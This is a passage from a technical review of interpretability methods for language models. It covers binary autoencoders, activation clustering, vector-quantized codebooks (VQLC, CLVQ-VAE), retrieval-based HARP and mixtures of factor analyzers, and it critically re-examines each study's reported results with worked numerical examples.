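The formula doesn't penalize frequent features consistently. A feature that is on for 1 percent of activations adds 0.07 to the penalty, one that is on for 50 percent adds 0.5, and one that is on for 90 percent adds 0.14. Above about 37 percent, training can lower the penalty by turning the feature on more often.

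Cho and colleagues report that their method avoids dense features. Their plots show mostly rare activations, whereas some features of ordinary SAEs are active very often. But when they score features, they count a feature as active at a token if it ranks in the top ten by log₂|h − p|, where h is 1 if the feature is on and 0 if it is off, and p is the average of h. A feature that is on for 90 percent of tokens gets −3.3 when it is on and −0.15 when it is off, so it counts as active mainly when it is off. This ranking is a sensible way to find surprising values, but it can hide the kind of feature that Quirke and colleagues describe. Testing the displacement argument would require knowing how often each feature is on.

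The table compares the Binary Autoencoder with a TopK SAE (k = 15) of the same size, trained on the same activations from Llama 3.2 models. A feature is scorable if it has enough active examples. To score a feature, a language model describes what five of the tokens that activate it have in common, then judges in separate queries whether that description fits other tokens that activate it.

| Model and layer | Loss, TopK | Loss, binary | Scorable, TopK | Scorable, binary | Score, TopK | Score, binary |
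|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 3,531 | 3,012 | 0.445 | 0.439 |
| 1B, layer 9 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 3,179 | 4,675 | 0.461 | 0.394 |
| 1B, layer 11 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 3,417 | 5,464 | 0.452 | 0.382 |
| 1B, layer 14 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 2,702 | 6,120 | 0.418 | 0.323 |
| 3B, layer 20 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 3,234 | 9,308 | 0.425 | 0.348 |

The Binary Autoencoder has more scorable features in four of the five cases, but lower average scores and larger errors in all five. Cho and colleagues attribute the lower scores to complex features that are hard to put into words. At layer 11, the Binary Autoencoder's best 3,500 features average 0.574, but comparing this with the average of all features in another SAE is unfair. The scoring method uses no examples where the feature is inactive, so it hardly penalizes descriptions that are too broad.

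They then reintroduced strengths, limited to discrete levels, by letting several on-or-off units share one direction. Two units, read as a binary number, give the strengths 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The results are for layer 11 of the 1B model, with a smaller language model as judge.

| Levels of strength | Loss | Scorable features | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (on or off) | 0.0110 | 5,464 | 0.360 |
| 4 | 0.0077 | 4,195 | 0.371 |
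| 8 | 0.0070 | 3,023 | 0.391 |
| 16 | 0.0066 | 2,841 | 0.376 |

Going from two levels to four lowered the loss by 30 percent, and going from two to sixteen lowered it by 40 percent. The number of directions stayed the same, but the encoder grew with each added unit, which may account for some of the improvement. The score dipped between eight and sixteen levels, but with more than two levels it always stayed above the on-or-off value of 0.360, so graded features were no harder to describe than on-or-off ones. Quirke and colleagues suggest combining on-or-off and continuous features in one dictionary and letting training determine the proportion, because only some concepts are a matter of degree.

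## Clustering and vector quantization of frozen activations

SAEs describe an activation as a sum of features. A simpler approach sorts activations into groups and describes each activation by its group, as a codebook with k = 1 does. One line of research began with clustering in 2022 and later moved to codebooks learned from the activations of already trained models.

### Clusters of words in BERT

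In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) studied which words the 12-layer language model BERT treats alike, without deciding in advance what to look for. They took about 210,000 word occurrences from 250,000 sentences of news text, excluding grammatical words and any word that occurred only once or more than ten times. They recorded a separate BERT activation for each occurrence, so the same word can fall into different clusters depending on its sentence.

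Their method, hierarchical clustering, starts with every activation as its own cluster and keeps merging two clusters until a chosen number remains, in this case 1,000. At each step it picks the merge that adds least to the squared distances between activations and their cluster's mean. If two clusters have n and m members and their means are a distance d apart, merging them adds

nm / (n + m) × d².

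Ward's method repeatedly merges the two clusters that add the least to the total squared distance between activations and their cluster means. Merging two single activations at a distance of 2 adds 2, while merging two clusters of ten whose means are the same distance apart adds 20, so small clusters tend to merge first. The merges form a tree that shows which clusters are closely related.

Three annotators looked at 279 of the clusters from BERT's last layer, along with the sentences the words came from, and found a meaningful relation in 243 (87 percent). Some distinctions were finer than those in standard linguistic categories. For example, decimal numbers in percentages and those in sums of money formed two neighboring clusters. Another cluster combined "Moms" and "Granny" with "housekeeper" and "Nanny", and included "housekeeping" from a headline about welfare staff that mentioned no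 women. A list of concepts drawn up in advance would probably have missed this association.

The 87 percent figure is hard to judge because any shared property counted, including capital letters or a common word ending. The annotators also labeled only the last layer, and there is no comparable figure for BERT's input word vectors, which may also form meaningful clusters.

Labeling can also be automatic. Dalvi and colleagues gave a cluster a label such as "plural noun" if 90 percent of its words had that label, and *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022) makes this threshold adjustable. Only 30 percent of the last layer's clusters matched a part of speech, but 50 percent did when the researchers merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes. Clusters based on spelling were most common in the lowest layers, and those based on grammar in the middle and upper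 ones.

Dalvi and colleagues tried assigning new words to the cluster with the nearest mean, as a vector quantization codebook would, but the results were inaccurate because the clusters had irregular shapes. Suppose one cluster covers 0 to 10 on a line, with its mean at 5, and another covers 11 to 13, with its mean at 12. A point at 9 belongs to the first cluster but is closer to the second mean. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to assign words to clusters, with 75 percent precision.

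Vector quantization assigns each activation to the nearest code, so a codebook with one code per cluster can't reproduce such irregular shapes. A long cluster would need several codes, or a description of the directions in which it extends, as in the mixtures of factor analyzers in the next section. The irregular shapes may be partly due to the clustering method, since hierarchical clustering never undoes an early merge.

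### Explaining a single prediction

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) used such clusters to explain individual predictions. Its method, LACOAT, first clusters a classifier's activations on its training texts into 400 or 600 groups. For a new text, it estimates how much each token contributed to the prediction with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the input changes step by step from zero to its actual value. It keeps the top tokens that account for half of the total contribution, and a second classifier, trained for this step, assigns each of their activations to a cluster. Finally, ChatGPT describes what the cluster has in common with the text.

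BERT and similar classifiers base their predictions on a special classification token. In the last layer of the sentiment classifiers, this was the most important token, so the explanation consisted of other reviews whose classification tokens were in the same cluster. In one example, BERT misclassified a negative review as positive, and the cluster contained reviews with mixed opinions. Replacing "laughing" with "kidding" corrected the prediction and moved the token to a cluster containing critical reviews.

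Four annotators judged explanations for 50 texts. The explanations helped them understand the prediction in 44 cases and made no difference in six. ChatGPT's descriptions alone helped in 17 cases, made no difference in 29 and hindered understanding in four.

The displayed cluster may be wrong. On the sentiment task, the classifier that assigns BERT's last-layer activations to clusters picked the correct cluster 68 percent of the time, although it ranked the correct cluster in its top five 94 percent of the time.

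A more basic problem is that last-layer clusters mostly follow the model's prediction. Yu and colleagues labeled a cluster positive or negative if more than 90 percent of its members came from reviews of that class. By this rule, 95 percent of RoBERTa's clusters were either positive or negative, and the label of the most important token's cluster matched the predicted class more than 99 percent of the time. Knowing that this token is in a positive cluster therefore adds almost nothing to the prediction. The useful information is how one positive cluster differs from another, which these labels don't capture.

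### VQLC: a codebook instead of clustering

Hierarchical clustering compares all pairs of activations. Dalvi and colleagues give a figure of about 400 GB of memory for 200,000 activations, so they discarded most of their text. A 2026 paper by Yu and colleagues replaces the clustering with a small VQ-VAE called VQLC (Vector Quantized Latent Concepts).

The encoder adds a linear map of the activation to a correction from a small network with 128 hidden units, then normalizes the result:

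z = LN(W a + b + r(a)),

where a is the activation, r the small network and LN the normalization. The nearest of 400 codes replaces z, and a decoder of similar design rebuilds the activation. The codes follow moving averages, and a code that goes unused for 100 training steps moves to an encoder output that the codebook currently fits badly.

A "farthest-first" procedure chooses the starting codes. It begins with the encoder output farthest from the mean, then repeatedly adds the output farthest from its nearest chosen code. For the points 0, 1, 5, 10 and 12 on a line, it picks 12, then 0, then 5. This spreads the codes out but favors outliers. Yu and colleagues compared it with random starting codes that did not come from the data. That baseline should be easy to beat, but it gave better results in one of four settings. They did not compare the procedure with a k-means start, a common choice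 for codebooks.

After training, VQLC assigns all the training activations to codes once more and averages the encoder outputs for each code. These averages are the concept vectors, and the words assigned to a code show what it stands for. For news articles, one code contained names of baseball players, another contained names of English football clubs, and a third contained words about drugs and cancer treatment.

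In tests with movie reviews and a Qwen model, VQLC needed 2.54 GB of memory and about 9 minutes for 500,000 activations, while k-means needed 17.52 GB and about 7 minutes. Hierarchical clustering took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 activations, needed 228.99 GB for 200,000, and failed on larger sets.

VQLC has a large advantage over hierarchical clustering, but its advantage over k-means probably has little to do with codebooks. VQLC saves memory by processing the data in small batches, and k-means can do the same. Comparing VQLC with a batched version of k-means would show whether any advantage remains.

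### CLVQ-VAE: codes that predict a higher layer

VQLC reconstructs the activation it receives, while CLVQ-VAE, the method in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, uses activations from one layer to predict those of a higher one, for example layer 12 from layer 8 in BERT and RoBERTa. The residual stream carries much of the same information from layer to layer, so the researchers hope that one code can represent what would otherwise appear as a separate concept in each layer.

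The decoder is a six-layer transformer that receives the codes for the whole text and the encoder outputs from before the lookup. It could learn to rely on the encoder outputs and ignore the codes. The researchers therefore trained a version whose decoder receives only the codes. In eight of nine settings, this made the codes more similar to one another. On movie reviews in BERT, their average cosine similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.76. Removing a code's direction from an activation also did less damage in seven of the nine settings.

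The extra input thus seems to make the codes more distinct, but it is unclear how much of the prediction depends on them. The comparison doesn't include the two versions' prediction errors, which would help settle this.

The researchers also varied the codebook size for RoBERTa on movie reviews. They define "utilization" as the perplexity divided by the number of codes, so it measures how evenly the assignments are spread across the codes rather than how many codes are in use.

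| Codes | Perplexity | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.1 | 60.2% |
| 100 | 49.6 | 49.6% |
| 400 | 139.2 | 34.8% |
| 800 | 168.4 | 21.1% |
| 1,200 | 184.9 | 15.4% |

Tripling the codebook from 400 to 1,200 codes adds only about 46 effective codes. Utilization is high at 50 codes, but different concepts have to share a code. The researchers chose 400 as a compromise. Their data came from about 14,000 training examples of one kind of text, so these figures are weak evidence of how many codes a language model would need for text in general.

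### Removing a concept's direction

The main evidence that these concepts matter comes from removing them. LACOAT subtracted a cluster's mean from the classification token's last activation in RoBERTa. Accuracy on sentiment fell from 96.3 to 55.9 percent, and 44 percent of predictions changed. Subtracting a random vector of the same length changed 0.14 percent of predictions. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, removing the concept changed only 9 percent of predictions, perhaps because several concepts share the relevant information.

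A random vector is a weak control because, in RoBERTa's 768 dimensions, it is nearly orthogonal to almost anything the classifier uses. The sentiment result also has a simpler explanation. An activation minus its cluster's mean may be close to zero, and a classifier that always receives near-zero input will tend to give the same answer. With two equally common classes, that changes about half of the predictions, whatever the cluster represents.

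The two codebook studies instead remove a direction by projection, as described in the first section. Yu and colleagues measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its prediction on movie reviews, online comments and news articles. The table gives averages over the three datasets.

| Model | VQLC | K-means | Hierarchical clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.574 | 0.498 | 0.577 |
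| RoBERTa | 0.562 | 0.567 | 0.562 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.070 | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.151 | 0.141 | 0.142 |

VQLC has the highest overall average, 0.339, followed by hierarchical clustering at 0.333. K-means averages 0.308, and two-thirds of its gap to VQLC comes from one case, BERT on news articles. VQLC's clearest lead is on Llama, where all the effects are small.

Another problem with VQLC is that its concept vectors are averages of encoder outputs, but the researchers remove them from the original activations. The encoder has learned its own linear map, so a direction in its output may not mean the same thing in the original activations. K-means and hierarchical clustering avoid this problem because they work on the original activations.

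### When accuracy falls below chance

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery* uses a different measure. The researchers trained a small probe to predict the label from an activation that represents the whole text. They then found the token that contributed most to the model's prediction, removed the direction of that token's code, and tested the probe again without retraining it. CLVQ-VAE had the lowest probe accuracy, which they count as best, in five of 12 settings, hierarchical clustering in three, a VQ-VAE that rebuilds its own layer in two, and SAEs in two.

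Four of the five wins are by about one percentage point or less over the VQ-VAE that reconstructs its own layer. Predicting a higher layer made a large difference in two other settings, but another method won there.

As a control, the researchers also removed the directions of other codes in use, preferring those far from the correct one. The table shows the probe's accuracy in five of the settings.

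| Model and task | Unchanged | Correct code removed | Another code removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, movie reviews | 87.8% | 5.9% | 62.0% | 81.9% |
| RoBERTa, news | 72.8% | 9.9% | 28.6% | 68.8% |
| RoBERTa, online comments | 91.2% | 61.3% | 88.9% | 91.2% |
| BERT, movie reviews | 82.5% | 53.1% | 77.6% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, news | 88.8% | 75.4% | 71.4% | 88.8% |

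Removing the correct code did more damage than removing another code in eight of the nine settings with this control, all except Qwen on news. This is better evidence than a comparison with random directions because it shows that the effect depends on which code the method chose.

The most striking result is the fall in probe accuracy on movie reviews from 87.8 to 5.9 percent, reported as a 93 percent drop. But with only two classes, a probe that had lost all information about the label would still be right about half the time. Reversing the answers of a probe that is right 5.9 percent of the time would make it right 94.1 percent of the time, so the removal must have flipped the information about the label instead of erasing it.

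An example with two coordinates shows how this can happen. The first coordinate is something that all activations share, and the second is the label, which is above zero for positive reviews and below zero for negative ones. The text has the activation (10, 1), and its most important word has the code (10, 3), which expresses the label more strongly. The part of the activation along the code is (9.45, 2.83), so removing it leaves (0.55, −1.83), in which the label has the opposite sign and is stronger than before.

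In general, removing the direction of a code (C, S) from an activation (c, s) changes the label coordinate s to

C(sC − cS) / (C² + S²).

When c and C are positive, the label of a positive review flips whenever S/C is greater than s/c, that is, when the label is a larger part of the code than of the activation. This is likely for a token chosen because it contributed most to the prediction. If the shared part C were zero, the removal would erase the label exactly.

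The codes seem to have a large part in common. In RoBERTa, their average cosine similarity was 0.91 on news, 0.75 on movie reviews and 0.58 on online comments. Removing the wrong code caused drops of 44, 26 and 2 percentage points, respectively, so the drop was larger where the codes were more similar.

The choice of direction may add information about the label, because it depends on a token that the researchers selected using the model's prediction. That would explain an odd result from RoBERTa's earlier layers. When codes from layer 4 predicted layer 8, the probe's accuracy on movie reviews was 53.7 percent, hardly better than guessing, and removing a code raised it to 70.7 percent. The researchers suggest that removing the code reduced noise, but removing a random direction didn't help.

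Ranking codes by lowest probe accuracy favors codes that flip the label over codes that erase it. Subtracting the average activation before computing the codes' directions would make flips less likely. Training a new probe on the altered activations would show whether any information about the label is left. A probe only shows what an activation contains, so testing whether the model uses that information would require passing the altered activation through the model's remaining layers.

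### Comparisons with sparse autoencoders

Yu and colleagues also compared VQLC with public SAEs from Qwen-Scope and Gemma Scope 2. In their main comparison, they grouped tokens by their most active SAE feature, averaged the activations in each group, and removed the direction of this average. On the Qwen model, VQLC changed the model's confidence by 0.444 on news and 0.296 on movie reviews, compared with 0.338 and 0.058 for the SAE groups.

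This comparison turns the SAE into a codebook that assigns each activation a single entry. It leaves out all but one of the active features and doesn't use that feature's own direction. In a second test, the researchers set the most active feature or the five most active features to zero, rebuilt the activation and ran the model on the result. The table gives the change in confidence for all versions.

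| Model and task | VQLC | SAE groups | One feature off | Five features off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, news | 0.444 | 0.338 | 0.030 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, online comments | 0.304 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.327 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, movie reviews | 0.296 | 0.058 | 0.043 | 0.062 |
| Gemma 3 4B, news | 0.180 | 0.021 | 0.197 | 0.229 |
| Gemma 3 4B, online comments | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.039 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 3 4B, movie reviews | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.013 |

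Turning off five SAE features had a larger effect than VQLC did in two of the six cases. Part of that effect could come from the SAE's reconstruction error, which this test doesn't separate from the effect of removing the features. VQLC had a larger effect in the other four cases, but it had two advantages. It was trained on activations from the task, while the SAEs were trained on general text. Also, a VQLC vector summarizes what a group of activations has in common, while an SAE feature is meant to be a small part of an activation, so removing the vector should have a larger effect even if the SAE describes the activation better.

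In a similar comparison in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery*, removing the directions of the ten most active SAE features lowered the probe's accuracy by less than 2 percent in Llama and Qwen. The researchers suspect that SAEs split each concept over too many features. Another possible reason is that an SAE can store what all activations share in its constant offset, so its features need not contain the shared part that makes removing a code so destructive. In BERT, however, removing SAE directions lowered the accuracy on news from 74.6 to 26.6 percent, while with CLVQ-VAE it fell only to 64.9 percent.

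### Judges and readers

In both studies, language models also judged how well the concepts explained predictions. For VQLC, three models ranked the explanations for 50 texts in each of 12 settings. VQLC had the best average rank in eight settings, hierarchical clustering in three and k-means in one. The prompt had a field for each method's name, so it may have revealed which method produced each explanation.

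Four models rated explanations from CLVQ-VAE and three other methods on a scale of 1 to 3. The average ratings were 1.89 for CLVQ-VAE, 1.82 for a VQ-VAE that reconstructs its own input layer, 1.80 for an SAE and 1.68 for clustering. The differences are small, and the models' ratings hardly agreed on the news articles.

The gap was wider in the word-cloud study described in the section on VQ-VAEs, where readers guessed the model's prediction correctly 78.2 percent of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54.1 percent with clustering. With CLVQ-VAE, readers were also more confident (8.4 versus 6.0 on a ten-point scale) and agreed with one another more often. About half of the reviews in the study were ones the model had misclassified. One of these praised the actors' imitations of film stars, but its word cloud contained "fake", "parody" and "ripped", which may explain why the model classified it as negative.

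The effective sample is smaller than 266 answers per method. Because the readers mostly agreed, the number of reviews matters more than the number of answers, and the methods differ by only about five reviews out of 19. The study also didn't include word clouds from an SAE or from k-means, so we can't tell from it whether a codebook is easier to read than either.

All these tests of VQLC and CLVQ-VAE use text classification, mostly with activations from a model's upper layers. One code per activation suits this setting because a single distinction, such as positive versus negative, dominates the activations. A model that generates text must represent many independent things at once, and one code per activation works worst in that case. Yu and colleagues leave text generation to future work.

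### Retrieval without a codebook

A reader who interprets a code by looking at the texts assigned to it could instead skip the codebook and look up similar activations directly. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) do this in *Retrieval is Enough* with a method called HARP. They stored 26 million activations of Gemma 2 9B from about 3,900 documents, along with the text surrounding each activation. They subtracted the average activation from each one, because searches otherwise return mostly generic matches.

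A language model receives an activation without the text it came from, retrieves similar activations, and guesses what their texts have in common. It then averages the activations that fit the guess, removes the direction of this average from the original activation, and searches again with what remains. This lets it find several concepts in one activation.

Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with an SAE and with an "activation oracle", a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. One test used versions of Gemma trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. From an activation alone, and with only one search, HARP found the word or a closely related one 73 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the oracle and 51 percent for the SAE. When asked for the main concepts in a passage, HARP covered more of them than either alternative, though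 for legislative texts the researchers first had to add legal documents to the database.

HARP also detected given concepts better than the SAE, but that result isn't evidence for retrieval, because this test didn't involve searching the database. The analyst wrote 25 example sentences for each concept and computed a direction from the model's activations on them. This is close to an ordinary linear probe, and such probes were already known to do well against SAEs.

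The database resembles the limiting case from the first section, a dictionary with one entry for every data point, which explains nothing by itself. With HARP, the analyst has to interpret each activation from scratch, so each question requires several calls to a language model, and there is no finite list of concepts to count or read through. The comparison did not include VQLC or CLVQ-VAE, so it is unknown whether a codebook would find anything that a search misses.

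## Mixtures of factor analyzers: regions plus local directions

Clustering and codebooks with k = 1 record which group an activation belongs to, but not where it lies within the group. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) record both. They divide a model's activation space into regions and give each region a few directions of its own. An activation then has a discrete region index and continuous coordinates within that region. They use the mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical method from 1996, and know of no earlier use of it on language models.

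### How the model works

Each region j has a centroid μⱼ, which resembles a code, and a matrix Wⱼ. The columns of Wⱼ, called loadings, are the directions in which the region's activations vary most. The model treats an activation a from region j as

a = μⱼ + Wⱼz + ε,

where z holds one coordinate for each loading and ε is noise. Both follow normal distributions, so each region is a Gaussian cloud that is long in the directions of its loadings and thin in all others. Its covariance is Cⱼ = WⱼWⱼᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is a diagonal matrix with the noise variance of each coordinate.

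Instead of choosing the nearest centroid, an MFA uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that the activation came from each region:

rⱼ = πⱼ N(a | μⱼ, Cⱼ) / Σᵢ πᵢ N(a | μᵢ, Cᵢ).

Here πⱼ is the share of all activations that belong to region j, and N is the density of the region's cloud at a. This is a soft assignment, since several regions can share an activation. The best estimate of the coordinates within a region is

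ẑⱼ = (I + WⱼᵀΨ⁻¹Wⱼ)⁻¹ WⱼᵀΨ⁻¹(a − μⱼ),

and the rebuilt activation is the average of μⱼ + Wⱼẑⱼ over all regions, weighted by rⱼ.

Training starts with random loadings and centroids from k-means. Starting with random centroids instead often led to poor solutions. Gradient descent then adjusts all the parameters jointly to minimize the average of −log Σⱼ πⱼ N(a | μⱼ, Cⱼ) over the training activations, which raises their probability under the model. The soft assignment changes smoothly with the parameters, so training needs no straight-through estimator.

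Suppose the activation is (3, 1) and there are two equally common regions with one loading each. The noise variance is 1 in both coordinates.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid | (6, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Loading | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Squared distance from (3, 1) | 9 + 1 = 10 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Squared distance divided by variance | 9/10 + 1/1 = 1.9 | 4/1 + 1/10 = 4.1 |
| Probability | 0.75 | 0.25 |
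| Coordinate ẑ | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Rebuilt activation | (3.3, 2) | (1, 1.1) |

Region A has a variance of 3² + 1 = 10 in the horizontal direction and 1 in the vertical direction, and region B has these variances swapped. The density falls exponentially with half the scaled distance, so the probabilities of A and B are in the ratio e^(−0.95) to e^(−2.05), or about three to one. A is more probable because the activation lies roughly along the direction in which A varies most. A codebook would instead assign the activation to B, whose centroid is nearer, with a squared error of 5. Reconstructing the activation from region A alone in the MFA gives a squared error of 1.09, and the weighted average of both regions' reconstructions, (2.73, 1.78), gives 0.68.

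The loadings of a region are not unique. Suppose a region has the loadings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and an activation has the coordinates 1 and 1. Rotating both loadings by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (−0.71, 0.71, 0), and the same activation now has the coordinates 1.41 and 0. The shape of the cloud and the training loss stay the same. The data therefore determine the plane that the loadings span, but a second training run could find different loadings within it, so interpreting a single loading is risky.

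### What the regions contain

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve MFAs on residual-stream activations from layers 6 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 8 and 22 of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained three per layer, with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions. Each MFA had ten loadings per region and was trained on 100 million activations from general text.

A language model labeled a sample of the regions based on 25 typical passages from each. Narrow regions contain a single token or pattern, such as the word "in" across different contexts, while broad ones contain many words on one theme, such as films or emotions. In Gemma, the share of narrow regions grew with the number of regions, whereas in Llama most regions were broad even when there were 32,000. Gemma's activations thus seem to group mainly by token and Llama's mainly by meaning. The researchers suggest that differences in architecture may be partly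 responsible.

To see what the parts do, they changed activations and recorded which words became more likely.

| Region | Moving toward the centroid | Adding one loading | Adding another loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genres (broad) | thriller, horror, sitcom | fantasy, tale, RPG | detective, espionage, spy |
| "National" (narrow) | Association, Institute, Museum | League, Football, Hockey | Commission, Committee, Congress |
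| "Developing" (narrow) | methodologies, rapidly, scalable | symptoms, leukemia, jaundice | countries, nations, continent |

The researchers chose these examples, and they interpreted single loadings even though the loadings can be rotated freely. They also had the language model label each end of a loading as semantic (about meaning) or syntactic (about form). Loadings were more often semantic in broad regions and in MFAs with more regions. But human annotators found this distinction hard to make. Their average agreement on 58 loadings was only 0.29 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed perfectly on which regions were narrow or broad.

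### Concepts that need several regions

Each region is a straight, stretched cloud, so a concept whose activations lie along a curve needs several of them. If the activations form a circle of radius 1, one region with two loadings could cover the whole disk, but it would be densest in the middle, where there are no activations. Four regions, each stretched along a quarter of the circle, fit better. A straight line joining the ends of a quarter circle is up to 0.29 away from the curve. With eight regions, the largest gap is 0.08.

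Shafran and colleagues looked for such groups by linking each region to those with the nearest centroids. One group covered emotions, with separate regions for happiness and surprise. For 670 regions from the MFAs with 8,000 regions, a language model judged whether each of the three nearest neighbors shared the region's theme. At least one did for 61 percent of the regions, and all three did for 20 percent. Neighbors presumably share themes much more often than randomly chosen regions do, but they report no such comparison.

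This makes an MFA awkward for a reader who wants one code per concept. The index may identify only part of a concept, and then the reader has to find the neighboring regions and decide where the concept ends. In a broad region, the index might identify the topic only as fiction, leaving the genre in ten continuous coordinates whose axes are arbitrary. The reader can still count how often each region occurs, but has to choose a direction and a threshold before counting how often a distinction within it occurs.

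### What the local directions add to clustering

The table gives the mean squared reconstruction error on Wikipedia text, which is comparable only within a row.

| Model and layer | SAE | MFA, 1,000 regions | MFA, 32,000 regions | K-means, 32,000 centroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
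| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

An MFA with 1,000 regions matches or beats k-means with 32,000 centroids in every layer, even though it stores only 11,000 vectors. This is strong evidence that activations within a region vary mainly along a few directions, which plain clustering discards.

Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs always reconstruct activations better than MFAs, but in their figures the MFA does better on layer 8 of Llama and, with 32,000 regions, on layer 18 of Gemma. On layer 8, even k-means beats the SAE by a wide margin, so that SAE probably handles some of these activations very badly. MFAs have trouble with unusual text, because if an activation lies far from every region in the training data, even the nearest region may fit it poorly.

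### Are the parts easier to interpret?

Shafran and colleagues state in their introduction that, on average, 75 percent of active SAE features were not directly interpretable from the context. Their experiment reports a slightly different quantity. It splits each rebuilt activation into parts and computes

interpretable share = summed length of the interpretable parts / summed length of all parts.

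For an MFA, the parts are one centroid and one offset from it. For an SAE, they are all the active features, each multiplied by its strength. The average share was 0.96 for MFAs and 0.29 for SAEs, based on 50 activations per method. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, the predecessor of Gemma Scope 2, and Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama.

The interpretability tests for SAE features and MFA offsets were different. An SAE feature counted as interpretable if a language model judged its Neuronpedia description to be relevant to the token. The model agreed reasonably well with graduate students, with a kappa of 0.61 on 100 labels. A feature with a poor description would fail, and so might one that affects the next word without describing the current one. For the MFA offsets, students compared the activation's nearest neighbors within the region with the points farthest from it, and looked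 for a concept that only the neighbors shared. This test didn't use written descriptions, so an offset couldn't fail because of a poor one.

The MFA also has only two parts to explain, and a part can be interpretable without describing everything in the activation. The result supports the claim that an MFA gives a short explanation that people can usually follow, but it is weak evidence that three quarters of SAE features have no clear meaning.

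### Finding what the model uses

Localization tests measure whether a method can isolate the part of an activation that stores a particular piece of information. In RAVEL, a test from the MIB benchmark, the researcher replaces the part that supposedly encodes a city's continent with the corresponding part from another city, then checks whether the model's answer changes to match. MCQA, also from MIB, does the same for the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

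In the table, PCA (principal component analysis) uses the directions of greatest overall variance. DBM, a supervised baseline, learns from labeled examples which coordinates to swap, and DAS learns the best directions from such examples. The SAE and MFA also use labels, to learn a mask that selects which of their components to swap.

| Model and task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
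| Gemma 2 2B, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
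| Llama 3.1 8B, MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The MFA beats the SAE on all eight tasks, DBM on five, and DAS on two. For this comparison, the researchers trained new MFAs with 25 to 250 regions on the benchmark's own training texts, instead of using the large ones described above, and reported the best settings. The SAEs were large, general-purpose dictionaries, so some of the MFA's advantage over them may come from its specialization.

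Two further experiments show which parts of the MFA matter. On RAVEL, using only the centroids gave nearly the same results in Gemma. A single factor analyzer, which has loadings but no division into regions, also matched the full MFA. Information about continents and countries is evidently accessible either way, so these tasks don't show that regions are necessary. On MCQA, however, Gemma's score fell from 80 to 39 percent with centroids alone and to 35 percent with a single factor analyzer, so this task required both the regions and the directions inside them.

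### Steering toward a centroid

To steer a model with an MFA, one moves an activation part of the way toward a centroid:

a ← (1 − α)a + αμⱼ.

With α = 0.5, the activation (3, 1) moves halfway toward (6, 2), to (4.5, 1.5). Steering with an SAE usually adds a multiple of a feature's direction instead, with no natural stopping point. This difference matters for centroids because they are places that activations occupy. Adding centroids as if they were directions lowered the average score in one layer of Gemma from 0.24 to 0.12.

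In the main experiment, the models continued the words "I think that" while the researchers steered them toward one of 250 randomly chosen centroids or SAE features per layer. The steering score is again the harmonic mean of a language model's ratings from 0 to 2, this time for the intended concept and for fluency. It is taken at the best of about 15 steering strengths.

On Gemma, the median score with MFAs was roughly twice that with SAEs. On Llama the improvement was about a third, though layer 8 was an exception and pulled the average down. The gain came from expressing the concept more clearly, while fluency fell somewhat. In layer 18 of Gemma, fluency averaged between 0.85 and 0.90 with MFAs and 1.00 with SAEs. Adding more regions did not consistently improve the results. Both prompting and ReFT-r1, which learns directions from labeled examples, worked better than MFAs and SAEs.

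Each method steered toward its own concepts, which makes the methods harder to compare. A theme such as superheroes is probably easier to express after "I think that" than a narrow grammatical feature. Testing both methods on the same concepts would separate the quality of the steering from the difficulty of the target.

### Sums of concepts

An MFA has the same difficulty with sums of concepts as a codebook with one code per activation. Suppose one concept contributes (4, 0) and another (0, 4), so text with both has the activation (4, 4). An equal blend of the two centroids gives (2, 2), because the probabilities describe uncertainty about which region is correct and must add up to 1. The MFA therefore needs a third region for the combination, unless a loading can supply the second concept, as it sometimes can. But then the same concept has to appear again as a separate direction in every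 region where it occurs. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, on the Alignment Forum, includes an early form of this objection, that a small region may mean one thing overall and still combine several features that clustering can't separate.

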